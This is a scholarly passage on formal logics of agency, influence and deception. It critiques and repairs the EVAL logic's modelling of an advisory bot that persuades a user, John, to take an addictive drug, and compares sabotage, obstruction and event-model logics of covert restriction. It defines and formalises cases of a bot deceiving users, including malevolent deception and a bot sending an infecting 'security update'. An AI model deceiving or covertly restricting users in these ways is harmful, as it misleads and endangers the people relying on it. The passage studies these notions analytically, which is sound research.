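Ann now guarantees only that John will deliberately see to φ *if* he chooses rationally. Step 3 no longer follows, because φ may be false in the histories where he chooses irrationally. In the fruit example, "she eats the banana" is not settled, because there is a history in which the neighbour eats the pear.

Lorini and Sartor treat the neighbour's choice as free even though her preferences and the missing apple determine it. They rely on the philosopher G. E. Moore, who held that people act freely if they would have acted otherwise had they chosen to. Readers with a stricter definition of freedom will probably not accept that the neighbour eats the banana voluntarily, but they can still use the operator to predict what she will do.

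One can also challenge step 5 of the impossibility result. In an older logic of action by Ingmar Pörn, one agent can consistently bring it about that another agent brings something about. Lorini and Sartor reply with their causal argument for the "not inevitable" clause, and add that Pörn's logic cannot represent time, although the influencer's act must come before the act it influences.

### The restrictor has to act first

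Both EVAL and its forerunner assume that choices are independent, so no agent can remove another's option at the moment the other is choosing. For example, if Ann can hide the pills now and John can take one now, there is a history in which she hides them and he takes one.

Ann cannot see to it that John is deliberately doing something *at this moment*. Suppose she could see to it that John deliberately sees to it that φ. Since John acts deliberately, φ is false in some open history. By independence, Ann's choice can be combined with the choice John makes in that history. In the combined history, Ann's choice guarantees that John sees to it that φ, so his choice there guarantees φ. But he makes the same choice in the history where φ is false, which is a contradiction.

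A restrictor therefore has to act at least one step before the choice she wants to prevent. The formal version of John's story in Bonnet and colleagues has this timing:

| Step | What the agents do | What is true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bot recommends the drug, and Ann does not hide it | John believes that taking the drug is his only good option |
| 2 | John takes a pill while Ann hides the rest | John has swallowed a pill and has none left |
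| 3 | John does nothing | John has not swallowed another pill |

At step 2, John swallows the pill even though Ann is clearing out the closet. Before the joint action changes anything, EVAL checks whether he has the drug, and he does. Ann's influence concerns step 3. This fits the story, in which John starts taking the drug and then stops.

### When only one option remains

Hiding the pills is supposed to leave John with nothing to decide, so the 2014 operator does not count it as influence by Ann. Lorini and Sartor prove that whenever one agent influences another to bring about φ, it remains possible at the next moment that φ will be false. If John cannot take a pill, "John takes no pill" is settled, and he cannot deliberately see to something settled. His one remaining option still counts as rational, since every agent always has a rational choice. The operator's conditional, that if John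 chooses rationally he deliberately sees to it that he takes no pill, is therefore false.

This result is reasonable if influence means guiding someone's voluntary action. Locking a door does not lead the person inside to decide to stay. But Ann has plainly changed what John does, and a model of an advisory system needs some way to record this. One solution is to treat influence on *inaction* separately:

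i influences j not to bring about φ = [i dstit] X (Rat_j → ¬[j dstit]φ)

In words, i deliberately sees to it that j, if rational, will not deliberately see to φ. Ann meets this condition because John cannot deliberately take a pill once the pills are gone, and this result was not inevitable. If she had left them in the closet, a rational John would have taken one even though he could have abstained.

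EVAL's single influence operator covers both cases. Its definition uses the deliberative operator for the influencer and the weaker Chellas operator for the user. In the Chellas sense, an agent with only one option sees to everything that is settled, so John sees to it that he takes no pill. Bonnet and colleagues also show that someone who can only do nothing is rational in both the optimistic and the pessimistic sense. The drawback is that EVAL does not distinguish steering a choice from making it impossible. Bonnet and colleagues mention that deliberative versions of the rational operators could be defined, and a modeller can use these to keep the two apart. The difference may matter for deciding who is responsible for what the user did.

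The 2014 operator is also too broad, because it requires only that the influencer's choice be *sufficient* for the user's action. If John would leave the pills alone whatever Ann did, then under this definition she influences him to leave them alone even by doing nothing. Lorini and Sartor therefore define strong influence, which also requires that the user's rational action was not already inevitable.

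The following table compares the four operators. It assumes that the influencer knows what her choice will achieve, as EVAL requires.

| Case | Influence (2014) | Strong influence (2014) | Influence on inaction | Influence in EVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The apple is gone, and the neighbour eats the banana, not the pear | Yes | Yes | Yes: not to eat the apple | Yes |
| Ann removes John's option of taking pills that he would have taken | No | No | Yes | Yes |
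| Ann removes John's option of taking pills that he would have left alone | No | No | No | No |
| Ann leaves the pills, and John would leave them alone whatever she did | Yes | No | No | No |

Even strong influence is a fairly weak condition. Someone who eats the *pear* strongly influences her neighbour to eat the apple, although she has taken nothing that the neighbour wanted. The condition holds because she could have eaten the apple herself, and the neighbour would then have chosen the banana. EVAL gives the same result. To avoid this result, a modeller would have to specify the relevant alternative, such as eating nothing, and compare the actual choice with that.

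### A missing rule in EVAL's example

EVAL's verdict on Ann depends on a step that does not follow from its definitions. Bonnet and colleagues argue that since Ann hides the drug, John has only one possible action, which is to do nothing. But in EVAL, an agent can do something if and only if the agent does it in some history through the current moment:

can(take) = ◇choose(take)

The rules about possession concern an action's effects. Taking the drug works only if John has it, so hiding the pills makes taking them ineffective. However, no rule, and no constraint on EVAL models, excludes the histories in which John goes to the closet and performs the action "take" anyway.

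This matters beyond wording because the conclusion about Ann can fail. Under the example's rules, "John has ingested the drug" becomes false when John does something other than take it. If he performs "take" at an empty closet, no rule sets the statement's truth value, so it keeps its old one. He swallowed a pill at step 2, so the statement stays true at step 3. If performing "take" is also a rational choice for him at that point, Ann has not seen to it that a rational John will not have the drug in his body.

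The repair is to add the missing link between possession and availability:

choose(take) → John has the drug

This has to hold at every world, both now and after any sequence of joint actions. After Ann hides the pills, John does not have the drug in any world of the next moment, so he does not take it in any of them. Everything else he might do makes "John has ingested the drug" false, which is the result that Ann's influence requires. (The premise about what Ann knows needs a repair of its own.)

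In EVAL, agents always know which actions they can choose, so a side effect of the new rule is that John knows his option is gone as soon as Ann removes it. This is harmless in the example, since EVAL agents observe every action anyway. It fits less well when a shopping assistant quietly drops a product from its search results, because the user may keep looking for the product.

An alternative repair keeps "take" available but changes its effect, so that taking from an empty closet makes "John has ingested the drug" false. John can then go to the closet, but in vain. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Mittelmann et al., 2025) describes a similar design from research on norms for multi-agent systems. A regimenting norm redirects a forbidden transition back to the state where it started, so the agents keep all their actions but the forbidden one has no noticeable effect. A sanctioning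 norm keeps the transition but redirects it to a copy of the original target state marked with a fine, which gives the agents a reason to avoid the action without removing it from their options.

If regimentation means removing options, the availability rule fits better. If the user is not supposed to notice the restriction, changing the effect is the better starting point, although EVAL would also need a way to represent actions that some agents do not observe.

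### Logics that delete transitions

Another group of logics represents restriction directly, as a change to a graph. The user is a traveller who moves along the edges, and the restrictor, called the demon, deletes edges. Johan van Benthem introduced the first version, the sabotage game, together with sabotage modal logic. Gierasimczuk and Thoft (2026), in *Strategies in Sabotage Games*, illustrate the logic with a rail network. The operator ◆ deletes one edge anywhere in the network, and ◇ moves the traveller one step. The formula ◆◇Copenhagen is therefore true in Amsterdam if the demon can delete a connection and still leave a train from Amsterdam to Copenhagen.

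The logic can also express that the traveller can reach a goal g however the demon plays:

ρ₀ = g, and ρₙ₊₁ = g ∨ ◇■ρₙ

She wins if she is already at the goal or can move to a place from which she can still win whichever edge the demon deletes next. If there is at most one edge from any place to any other, she wins only if she starts at the goal or one step away from it. Otherwise, once she is one step away, the demon deletes the edge from there to the goal.

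A demon who wants to isolate the traveller earlier has to account for her movements. In one of Gierasimczuk and Thoft's graphs, deleting the two edges that leave the starting point would isolate a traveller who stayed there. Because she moves first, she escapes along one of them, and the demon then needs at least three rounds. Ann has the same problem if John can buy more pills while she is clearing out the closet.

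Sabotage modal logic cannot represent simultaneous moves, so Gierasimczuk and Thoft model the game in alternating-time temporal logic, which describes what groups of agents can achieve through strategies. In their simultaneous version, if the traveller chooses the edge that the demon is deleting, neither action has any effect, but the traveller has still made a choice. EVAL could treat the race for the closet the same way by letting John's attempt fail whenever Ann hides the pills at the same moment. This would not violate the independence of choices, which does not require every choice to succeed.

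*Reasoning About Dynamic Game Models Using Obstruction Logic* (Catta, Leneutre and Malvone, 2023) defines a game between a demon and a traveller. The demon first disables some of the edges that leave the traveller's position, and the total cost of these edges must stay within a budget. The traveller then moves, and the disabled edges are restored. The demon can never disable every edge leaving the traveller's position, so the traveller always has a move, unlike in a sabotage game. The central formula of obstruction logic states that the demon has a strategy within the budget that guarantees a given outcome whatever the traveller does.

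This last condition gives the opposite results to the 2014 operator. If each fruit is an edge with a cost of 1 and the demon wants the traveller to end up with the banana, disabling the edge to the apple is not enough, because she might go to the pear. In obstruction logic, the demon's strategy succeeds only if it disables both edges. The 2014 operator counts disabling the apple edge alone as influence, but not disabling both. Obstruction logic does not represent preferences, so a strategy has to work against every move the traveller could make, including foolish ones. This suits a security engineer facing an unknown attacker, which is the application the logic's inventors had in mind, but it misses any restriction that works by leaving the user a worse but still acceptable option.

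Ann's case requires permanent deletion, because hidden pills do not return to the closet after one turn. *On Angels and Demons* (Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann, 2026) adds permanent deletion in Strategic Deconstruction Logic. This lets the demon prepare long before the traveller arrives. For example, suppose a corridor leads to a hall with many doors, and the demon can lock one door for each step the traveller takes. If the corridor is long enough, only one door is still open when she reaches the hall. If each lock lasted only one turn, the demon could keep only one door closed when she chooses. An online shop could similarly narrow a customer's choice by removing one product at a time.

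The same paper adds an opposite figure, the angel, who creates edges. An angel can open a way out of an error state but cannot make the traveller use it. According to a footnote, a demon may be benevolent if it removes paths to bad states, which accurately describes Ann.

| Logic | What the restrictor changes | How long it lasts | Does the user always have a move? | Checking a formula in a given model |
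|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstruction logic | Edges leaving the user's position, within a budget | One turn | Yes | Polynomial time |
| Strategic Deconstruction Logic | Edges anywhere, within a budget | Permanently | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Regimenting norms, in the logic of Galimullin and colleagues | A transition, which returns to its starting state | Permanently | Yes | Polynomial time |

Some variants come closer to actual advisory systems. *Losing Connection* (2018) describes someone who follows hyperlinks in search of information while an opponent cuts links according to a rule, such as removing every link from the current page to pages of a certain kind. A content filter does roughly the same thing. *Coalition Obstruction Temporal Logic* (2025) lets several demons act together, and *A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models* (2025) adds real time.

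These logics appeal to a modeller mainly because a program can check what a restrictor can enforce in a given graph, and for some of these logics the check is quick. However, they describe what the demon *could* guarantee, while EVAL describes what Ann actually does and whether she could have acted otherwise. Their basic versions also cannot express knowledge or belief. Gierasimczuk and Thoft add a knowledge operator and give an example in which the traveller is one step from the goal but can see only how many edges leave her position. She has a winning strategy but does not know it, because another position that looks the same to her is further from the goal, and she would lose from there.

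## Stating what each agent must know

EVAL defines influence in terms of what the influencer knows given its choice, so the bot and Ann influence John only if they know enough about him. The modeller has to supply this knowledge as premises, and Bonnet and colleagues use nine. In the table, *suggest*, *hide* and *take* stand for "the bot chooses to suggest the drug", "Ann chooses to hide it" and "John chooses to take it".

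| | Formula | Plain reading | Whose knowledge | Needed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K_Bot □ B_John(suggest → X(¬pain ↔ take)) | John believes that if the bot suggests the drug, he will be free of pain exactly if he takes it | Bot | Bot's influence, deception |
| 2 | K_Bot □ B_John(suggest → X(take → ¬addicted)) | John believes that if the bot suggests the drug, taking it will not make him addicted | Bot | Bot's influence, deception |
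| 3 | K_Bot □ B_John X(good_John ↔ (¬addicted ∧ ¬pain)), and the same with K_Ann | John believes that things go well for him exactly if he is neither addicted nor in pain | Bot and Ann | Both influences, deception |
| 4 | K_Bot(suggest ∧ (suggest → K_John suggest)) | The bot will suggest the drug, and if it does, John knows | Bot, and John within it | Bot's influence, deception |
| 5 | K_Bot(□has ∧ ¬hide ∧ ◇¬take) | John has the drug, Ann is not hiding it, and John can refrain from taking it | Bot | Bot's influence, deception |
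| 6 | X K_Ann hide | At the next step, Ann knows that she will hide the drug | Ann | Ann's influence |
| 7 | K_Ann X◇(take ∧ has) | At the next step, John may have the drug and take it | Ann | Ann's influence |
| 8 | K_Bot □ X Rat_John | John will be optimistically rational | Bot | Bot's influence, deception |
| 9 | K_Bot □ X((ingested → addicted) ∧ (addicted ↔ bad_John)) | Ingesting the drug means addiction, and addiction is what makes things go badly for John | Bot | Deception |

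Premises 1 to 8 are meant to yield Proposition 4, whose conclusion is

Influences(Bot, John, X ingested) ∧ X Influences(Ann, John, X ¬ingested)

The bot influences John to ingest the drug, and at the next step Ann influences him not to. Premise 9 adds what the bot knows about addiction, which Proposition 5 uses to derive deception.

The published proof starts from John's beliefs. Once he has the message, premises 1 to 3 imply that he believes taking the drug is his only good option, and as a rational optimist he takes it. Bonnet and colleagues then argue that the bot brings this about deliberately, since John could have done nothing instead. Ann leaves John with one option by hiding the pills, and they treat her case "with the same method". The check that follows, including the counterexample and the repair, is original to this report.

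### Knowledge that removes the alternative

The trouble starts with premise 4, which says that the bot knows *ex ante* that it will suggest the drug.

1. In EVAL, an agent cannot know ex ante that it will perform one action if it can also perform another. The bot knows that it will suggest the drug, so it has no other option.
2. The bot therefore suggests the drug in every open history, and anything its choice guarantees is true in every open history too.
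3. An agent deliberately sees to a result only if the result is false in some open history. So the bot deliberately sees to nothing at all.

Influence requires the bot to see to something deliberately, so premise 4 is incompatible with the first half of the conclusion.

Deleting the bot's foreknowledge is not enough, because the rest of premise 4 has the same effect. It says that if the bot suggests the drug, John knows this at that very moment. What an agent knows ex ante is the same in all histories through a moment, and whatever is known is true:

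K_John suggest → □K_John suggest → □suggest

If John knows of the suggestion while the bot is making it, the bot could not have done otherwise. The idea behind the premise is sensible because John does read the message, but only one step after the bot makes the suggestion.

Premise 6 creates the same problem for Ann as premise 4 does for the bot. At the second step, she knows ex ante that she will hide the pills, so she has no alternative and does not hide them deliberately. This refutes the second half of the conclusion.

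A proposition whose conclusion contradicts its premises could still be vacuously true, if no model made all the premises true together. But one does, and it needs only a single history:

| Step | Bot | John | Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggests the drug | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| 2 | Does nothing | Takes the drug | Hides the rest |
| Later | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |

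The model has one world, in which John has the drug at the start, is never in pain or addicted, and the history is good for him. With only one world, what is true, what is settled, what an agent knows and what it believes are all the same, so the premises are easy to check. At step 2 John is free of pain and takes the drug (premise 1), he isn't addicted (2), and things go well for him (3). The bot makes its suggestion at step 1 and John knows it (4). At that step John has the drug, Ann isn't hiding it and John isn't taking it (5). At step 2 Ann hides it (6) while John has it and takes it (7). John is rational because he has only one option (8). But nobody in this model deliberately sees to anything, since nothing could have gone differently, so Proposition 4 is false as stated.

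The error probably comes from the word "knowingly". Bonnet and colleagues take the premises to mean that the bot knowingly makes the suggestion and that Ann knowingly hides the drug. That is ex post knowledge, which every EVAL agent has of its own action, but they wrote the operator for ex ante knowledge. With the ex post operator, the two clauses would be harmless but would add nothing beyond the fact that the agents act as they do.

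Some logics rule out this mistake by definition. In *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026), an agent at a decision point always has at least two possible actions and can tell them apart. However, the logic leaves out simultaneous actions, so it could not describe the step at which John takes a pill while Ann clears out the closet.

### Repairing the proposition

The obvious repair is to state the bot's suggestion as a fact and drop the statement that John is simultaneously aware of it. EVAL's update makes John aware of it anyway, because after the suggestion his information set contains only worlds in which the bot made it.

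The bot also needs an alternative, and an arbitrary one will not do. The bot has to bring about the conditional "if John is rational, he sees to it that he ingests the drug", and this conditional must be false in some open history. Bonnet and colleagues point to John's ability to do nothing. But if he refuses the drug irrationally, the conditional is still true. What the proof needs is an open history in which John is rational and does not take the drug:

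K_Bot ◇X(Rat_John ∧ ¬take)

In this history, the bot must act differently, for example by staying silent. So the bot must know how a rational John might behave without the message, which is a lot to know about a user.

Two further gaps concern John's beliefs. The published proof relies on the principle that if John believes φ will be true next, he will then believe φ. This fails when events surprise him so much that EVAL resets his beliefs. For example, if John is certain that Ann is about to hide the pills and she does nothing, he loses his trust in the bot's message along with everything else he merely believed, even if he had expected the message. The bot must therefore know that John doesn't rule out the suggestion, whatever the others do at the same time. It must also know that John finds it plausible that he will then take the drug, as Proposition 3 requires.

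The other gap is a timing error. Under premise 1, John is free of pain when he chooses if and only if he is about to take the drug, but the pill has not worked by then. In the story, John has back pain, which the bot's message does not relieve. If he believes that he is in pain and that nothing will relieve it before he chooses, premise 1 implies that he believes he will *not* take the drug. The relief has to come one step after the choice, and premises 2 and 3 need the same shift.

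With these changes, the premises look like this:

| Old premise | Replacement |
|---|---|
| 1 | K_Bot □ B_John(suggest → X(take ↔ X ¬pain)) |
| 2 | K_Bot □ B_John(suggest → X(take → X ¬addicted)) |
| 3 | K_Bot □ B_John XX(good_John ↔ (¬addicted ∧ ¬pain)) |
| 4 | suggest; K_Bot ◇X(Rat_John ∧ ¬take); and the bot knows that John does not rule out the suggestion, or his then taking the drug, whatever the others do |
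| 5 | K_Bot □(has ∧ ¬hide) |
| 6 and 7 | X hide; X K_Ann ◇X(Rat_John ∧ take) |
| 8 | Dropped, because influence concerns only what John does if he is rational |

The bot's influence now follows:

1. In every open history in which the bot suggests the drug, John next believes that taking it is good for him and that nothing else is. He also finds it plausible that he will take it.
2. As an optimist, his only rational choice is to take it.
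3. He has the drug, because Ann could not hide it at the first step. So if he is rational, he sees to it that he ingests it.
4. In some open history he is rational and doesn't take the drug, so this result was not inevitable.
5. The bot knows all of this given its choice, because steps 1 to 4 hold in every world it cannot rule out in which it makes the suggestion.

Premise 5 keeps its clause about Ann because of step 3. If the bot knows ex ante that she isn't hiding the drug, she cannot hide it at that step. This is a strong assumption, but the bot's choice has to guarantee the result whatever Ann does, and it couldn't if she could get to the closet first.

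Ann's influence depends on the rule that John can take the drug only if he has it. Once she has hidden the pills, this rule guarantees that John takes no pill at the third step. Ann also knows that if she had left them, a rational John might have taken another. The old premise 7 could not establish this because it applies one step too early, to the pill John takes while she is hiding the rest.

The repaired premises are consistent. One model that satisfies them has three versions of the drug (addictive, harmless or useless) and twelve courses of events for each, which makes 36 worlds. John can't tell the versions apart. If the bot recommends the drug, he finds it plausible only that the drug is harmless, and if the bot doesn't mention it, only that it is useless. In the actual world, the drug is addictive and both halves of Proposition 4 are true.

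### A message that freezes the facts

Both derivations also depend on how Bonnet and colleagues specify the action "suggest". They want a suggestion to have no effect on material facts, so they state that suggesting makes a fact true if it is already true and false if it is already false.

Such an action changes nothing on its own. But when simultaneous actions conflict, EVAL's rule keeps the disputed fact at its old value. A suggestion always pushes towards the old value, so it blocks any change that would happen at the same time.

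| While the bot is sending a message | Expected result | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ann hides the pills | John has no drug | John still has it |
| John takes his first pill | John has ingested the drug | He has not |
| John, who took a pill at the previous step, takes none | "Ingested" becomes false | It stays true |

An agent's choice must guarantee a result whatever the others do. If the bot is able to send a message while Ann is at the closet, she can't guarantee that the pills will be gone, even if it never sends one. This ability also undermines the bot's own influence, because John can't guarantee that he will ingest the drug if another message might arrive as he swallows.

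The example is also inconsistent on this point. A separate clause about possession covers every action by every agent, including the bot's suggestion, and under that clause Ann succeeds. Ingestion has a similar overlap. The modeller therefore has to choose between two different conditions for the same action and fact. Even if the more favourable clauses take precedence, a message still freezes pain and addiction, for which the example gives no other rule. A simple fix is to set both of the suggestion's effect conditions to "never" for every fact, since in EVAL facts that no action changes stay as they are anyway.

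### What the logic assumes about every agent

The modeller chooses the nine premises, but EVAL adds further assumptions about knowledge that hold in every model.

Under one axiom, every agent knows its own options, now and after any sequence of joint actions. If John can take a pill after a certain sequence, he knows that he can take one after that sequence, so he must also know that the sequence can happen. Every possible sequence leaves him some action to perform next, if only doing nothing, so he knows of each possible sequence that it can happen. The same goes for the other agents. John therefore knows in advance that Ann can hide the pills, and the bot knows everything that John and Ann could do. An EVAL model can't represent a user who doesn't know that a shopping assistant can remove products from its results.

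*I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) studies what an agent learns when its options change. Its logic has operators that grant an action to certain agents, or revoke it, in all states that meet a condition. An agent must have the same options in any two states it cannot tell apart, so an agent that gains or loses an option also learns whether the condition holds.

In one example, two robots are carrying an oxygen tank and may be in a salon, on a warm balcony or in the room of a patient called Bob. One robot has a temperature sensor, which tells it whether it is on the balcony but cannot distinguish the salon from Bob's room. The designers then give it the ability to turn right everywhere except in Bob's room. If the robot is in the salon, it now knows this because it can turn right and the air is not warm. Restrictions also carry information. If a pharmacy's website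 removes a painkiller only for customers it has classified as prone to addiction, a customer who knows the rule and sees the painkiller disappear learns how the site has classified them.

Galimullin and colleagues also let the modeller decide who else learns of the change. It can be public, as when a pawn is promoted in chess, or private, as when teammates in a board game keep it to themselves. But the agent that loses an option always finds out, so this logic cannot describe a user who fails to notice a restriction either.

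EVAL also assumes that knowledge is closed under logical consequence:

(K_i φ ∧ K_i(φ → ψ)) → K_i ψ

The derivations depend on agents knowing everything that follows from what they know. The bot knows what John believes and what a rational optimist does with such beliefs, so it knows what John will do if he is rational. This assumption may be acceptable for a program, provided that someone can establish what the program knows to begin with. For users, it hides a common way of being misled. Suppose John has read the name of the drug's active ingredient in its leaflet and once read that this ingredient is addictive, but has never connected the two. In EVAL he knows that the drug is addictive, so no message can persuade him that it is safe. Likewise, a seller who buries the decisive fact in forty pages of terms and conditions would count as having informed everyone who read them.

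*Towards a Logical Formalisation of Theory of Mind* raises this concern about epistemic logic in general. It questions whether the logic, with its idealisations, can model how real agents reason about one another's minds, and proposes a framework closer to the findings of cognitive science. The premises about John involve such reasoning because they describe what the bot knows about his beliefs.

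Finally, every agent observes every joint action. After Ann hides the pills, the only worlds that remain are those in which she has just hidden them, and "John has the drug" is false in all of them. John therefore knows that he has no pills, even if he was elsewhere when she hid them. No premise about John can change this, so EVAL cannot represent covert restriction.

Logics of action do not have to assume this. In Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's bomb story, Luther doesn't know what Ethan has done and cannot tell which of four moments he has reached. Their models require only that agents do not forget, so if Luther cannot tell two situations apart now, he could not tell their predecessors apart either. But the operators describe only results, so the modeller would have to enter the effects of hiding a pill by hand for each history.

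### Representing covert acts with event models

Dynamic epistemic logic is more systematic. An event model describes an action the way a possible-worlds model describes a situation. It consists of possible events, with arrows from each event to the events each agent considers possible when it happens. Each event has a precondition, which must be true for the event to happen, and a postcondition, which specifies what the event changes. EVAL's treatment of a joint action is close to the simplest case, a single event that everyone observes.

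*Semantic results for ontic and epistemic change* (van Ditmarsch and Kooi, 2008) illustrates the possibilities with Anne, Bill and a coin under a cup. Anne may look at the coin while Bill watches her, or without his noticing. She may also turn it over by sleight of hand, while Bill sees her looking and thinks she might have turned it. Ann's visit to the closet has similar variants, which need at most two events: *hide*, which makes "John has the drug" false, and *nothing*, which changes no facts. Suppose everyone knows beforehand that John has the drug.

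| How Ann hides the pills | Which events John considers possible when she does | What John believes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| In front of him | *hide* | He has no pills |
| He sees her at the closet but not what she does there | *hide* and *nothing* | Undecided |
| While he is out | *nothing* | He still has the pills |

The result contains a pair for every world and every event that can happen in it. An agent has an arrow from one pair to another if the agent has arrows between the two worlds and between the two events. In the last case of the table, one original world and two events give two pairs. In the actual pair, *hide* has happened and the pills are gone. Ann's arrow leads from this pair back to itself, so she knows what has happened. John's only arrow leads to the other pair, in which nothing has happened and the pills are still in the closet, so he has a false belief about his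 own options.

In *Seeing is Believing*, Bolander uses a model of this form for the Sally-Anne task, a psychological test for children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. Children pass if they answer that Sally will believe the marble is in the basket.

The model gives the right answer for that story, but Bolander points out that the event itself specifies that Sally doesn't see what Anne does. If Sally never leaves the room, the same event still gives her the false belief. Whether someone sees an action should depend on the situation, so he adds facts of the form "i sees j" and attaches conditions to the arrows. Ann's hiding the pills then becomes one general action, in which everyone who sees Ann learns of it and everyone else thinks that nothing has happened. This takes two events, however many agents there are. Standard event models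 would need 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 events for n agents, which is 5 for the three in John's story and 513 for ten.

Model size is a practical concern for systems that talk to many users in private. Schlögl, Kuznets and Cignarale (2026), in *Consistent update synthesis via privatized beliefs*, give an example in which each repetition of the same private message turns a model with N worlds into one with 2N − 1. A model that starts with two worlds has 1,025 after ten messages. To limit this growth, they keep only the worlds that can be reached from the actual one by following the agents' arrows. They also object that the standard method treats the whole model as common knowledge among the agents, which is a poor fit for private communication. Their own method gives each agent a separate part of the model, so a message to one user does not change anyone else's beliefs.

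Van Ditmarsch and Kooi prove that, with two technical restrictions, for any two finite situations some event model turns the first into the second, whatever the agents believed before. They call this result both strong and weak, because the present situation then does not constrain what may follow. A modeller who wants John to be deceived can write down an event that deceives him. The arrows in an event model therefore need as much justification as the premises in EVAL, for instance from a log of whether the interface displayed information about the missing product to the user.

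Three changes would bring covert acts into EVAL:

- After each step, an agent's information set would have to keep the worlds in which something else happened that looked the same to the agent. John would then not know whether Ann had hidden the pills. If he found only the worlds in which she had not hidden them plausible, he would falsely believe that he still had them.
- The axiom about known options would have to go, or "take" would have to remain available at an empty closet and simply fail. Otherwise John would notice the loss of the option even if he had not noticed Ann.
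- Something has to happen to John's beliefs when he opens the closet. In Bolander's models, agents who learn that such a belief is false end up with contradictory beliefs. EVAL's reset avoids this, although John would also lose his unrelated beliefs.

With these changes, Ann still influences John not to ingest the drug, because he does not take it whether or not he goes to the closet. But hiding the pills covertly may also make her a persuader. Suppose she could have removed them in front of him and chose to do it while he was out. Her choice then guarantees that he will believe he has the drug, and this belief was not inevitable. If she knows this, she persuades him of something false. If her only alternative was to leave the pills where they were, he would have believed he had the drug anyway, so she restricts his options without persuading him of anything.

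## Deriving that advice is deceptive

Bonnet and colleagues define deception by adding one condition to persuasion:

Deceives(i, j, φ) = Persuades(i, j, φ) ∧ B_i X¬φ

Agent i persuades j of φ while believing that φ will be false at the next moment, when j comes to believe it. One example is a student who tells a professor that family commitments left no time to study, when there were no such commitments.

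The new condition concerns what i believes, so φ may turn out to be true. If the bot wrongly thinks that a harmless drug is addictive and persuades John that it is safe, EVAL counts this as deception, even though John's new belief is true. *Beyond the Spell* (Icard and Fervari, 2024) mentions the verbal counterpart, a "subjective lie", which the speaker believes to be false but which is true. The traditional definition of deception, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, requires the resulting belief to be false, whereas *AI Deception* (2025), like EVAL, requires only that it conflict with the signaller's own belief. A modeller who prefers the traditional definition can add X¬φ.

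Bonnet and colleagues say they do not explicitly model deception by telling the truth. Their definition still covers many such cases, because φ is the belief the user ends up with, which need not be what the persuader said. In an example from *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014), a man who wants to marry his girlfriend truthfully tells her that he has a permanent job. He hopes she will infer that his income is stable, although he believes the company is about to go bankrupt. If he knows she will draw this inference, then in EVAL he deceives her about his income but not about the job.

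Bonnet and colleagues define four further notions. Smooth-talking is a form of persuasion, and the other three are forms of deception:

| Notion | Additional condition | Example from Bonnet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth-talking | Given its choice, i knows neither that φ will be true nor that it will be false | A journalist spreads a rumour without any idea whether it is true |
| Malevolent deception | B_i X(B_j φ → bad_j) | A website assures gamblers that they are certain to win |
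| Benevolent deception | B_i X(B_j φ → good_j) | An atheist philosopher promises people heaven so that they behave well |
| Reckless deception | Given its choice, i knows neither X(B_j φ → good_j) nor X(B_j φ → bad_j) | A politician makes a false promise without knowing whether believing it will be good for voters |

### The claim in Proposition 5

Proposition 5 applies these definitions to John's story. From premises 1 to 5, 8 and 9, Bonnet and colleagues conclude:

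MalevolentDeception(Bot, John, ingested ∧ ¬addicted)

Proposition 5 relies on premise 4, which mistakenly leaves the bot without an alternative. The one-history model that refutes Proposition 4 also satisfies premise 9 and contains no deception, so it refutes Proposition 5 as well. The repaired premises give the bot an alternative, but Proposition 5 still fails because of its timing.

Persuasion requires that at the next moment, when John has just received the message, he believes he has ingested the drug and is not addicted. But he has not taken a pill yet, and he knows this because EVAL agents observe every action, so he believes the claim is false. The premises imply only that he believes he will not become addicted *if* he takes the drug, which is also how Bonnet and colleagues describe the deception in words. Their formula would fit a user who swallows a pill just as the reassuring message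 arrives.

Premise 9 also has a timing problem. It states that at the next moment, John is addicted if and only if his history is bad for him. So if he is not addicted when the message arrives, the bot knows that his history is not bad. Actions never change utilities in EVAL, so his history is still not bad even if he then takes the drug and becomes addicted. The premise has to apply one step later, after he has had the chance to take a pill.

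The obvious repair is to use the conditional as the claim:

take → X¬addicted

Once John has the message, he believes that if he takes the drug, he will not become addicted. But to deceive him, the bot must believe that this conditional is false. A conditional of this kind is false only if its first half is true and its second half is false, so the bot must believe that John *will* take the drug and become addicted. A shop that expects one visitor in fifty to buy does not believe this about any particular visitor, so it could tell all of them that an addictive drug is safe without deceiving anyone about the conditional.

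A bot may fall outside the definition even if it is sure that its advice would persuade John to take the drug, because B_i represents what an agent believes before it chooses its own action. If the bot finds it plausible that it will stay silent and that John will then not take the drug, it does not believe that he will take it.

The same gap appears whenever the persuader's own action makes the claim false. Suppose John is unsure whether his computer is clean. A bot can send him a "security update" that will infect it, and he trusts such updates. If the bot sends the update, it knows that he will believe his computer is clean and that this will be false. But if it finds it plausible beforehand that it will send nothing, and the computer is clean at present, it does not believe ex ante that the computer will be infected. EVAL therefore does not count this as deception. The remedy is to use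 belief given the choice, parallel to ex post knowledge:

Bpost_i φ = for every action a of i: choose(a) → B_i(choose(a) → φ)

For John's drug there is a simpler solution, which is to make the claim a fact about the drug that no action changes. Let *safe* mean that the drug does not make people who take it addicted. The bot then deceives John about safety if five premises hold:

1. The bot recommends the drug.
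2. The bot knows that John believes: if it recommends the drug, the drug is safe.
3. The bot knows that John does not rule out the recommendation, whatever the other agents do at the same time.
4. The bot knows that there is an open history in which John will not believe next that the drug is safe.
5. The bot believes that the drug is not safe.

Premises 2 and 3 imply that, after every joint action that includes the recommendation, John believes the drug is safe. Premise 4 ensures that this belief was not inevitable. Both results hold in every world that the bot cannot rule out and in which it recommends the drug, so the bot knows, given its choice, that it is deliberately giving John this belief. It therefore persuades him, and by premise 5 it deceives him.

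These premises do not mention John's pain or whether he takes the pill. Malevolence, however, depends on what he does next, because the bot must believe that his history will be bad for him if he trusts the message. In the story, the bot expects John to choose rationally, take the pill and become addicted. Proving malevolence therefore again requires the assumption that John is rational, which the proof of influence could do without, but only as something the bot believes.

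### A model with four worlds

Bonnet and colleagues do not provide a model of deception, but four worlds are enough for one:

| | Bot recommends the drug | Bot keeps silent |
|---|---|---|
| Drug is unsafe | a | b |
| Drug is safe | c | d |

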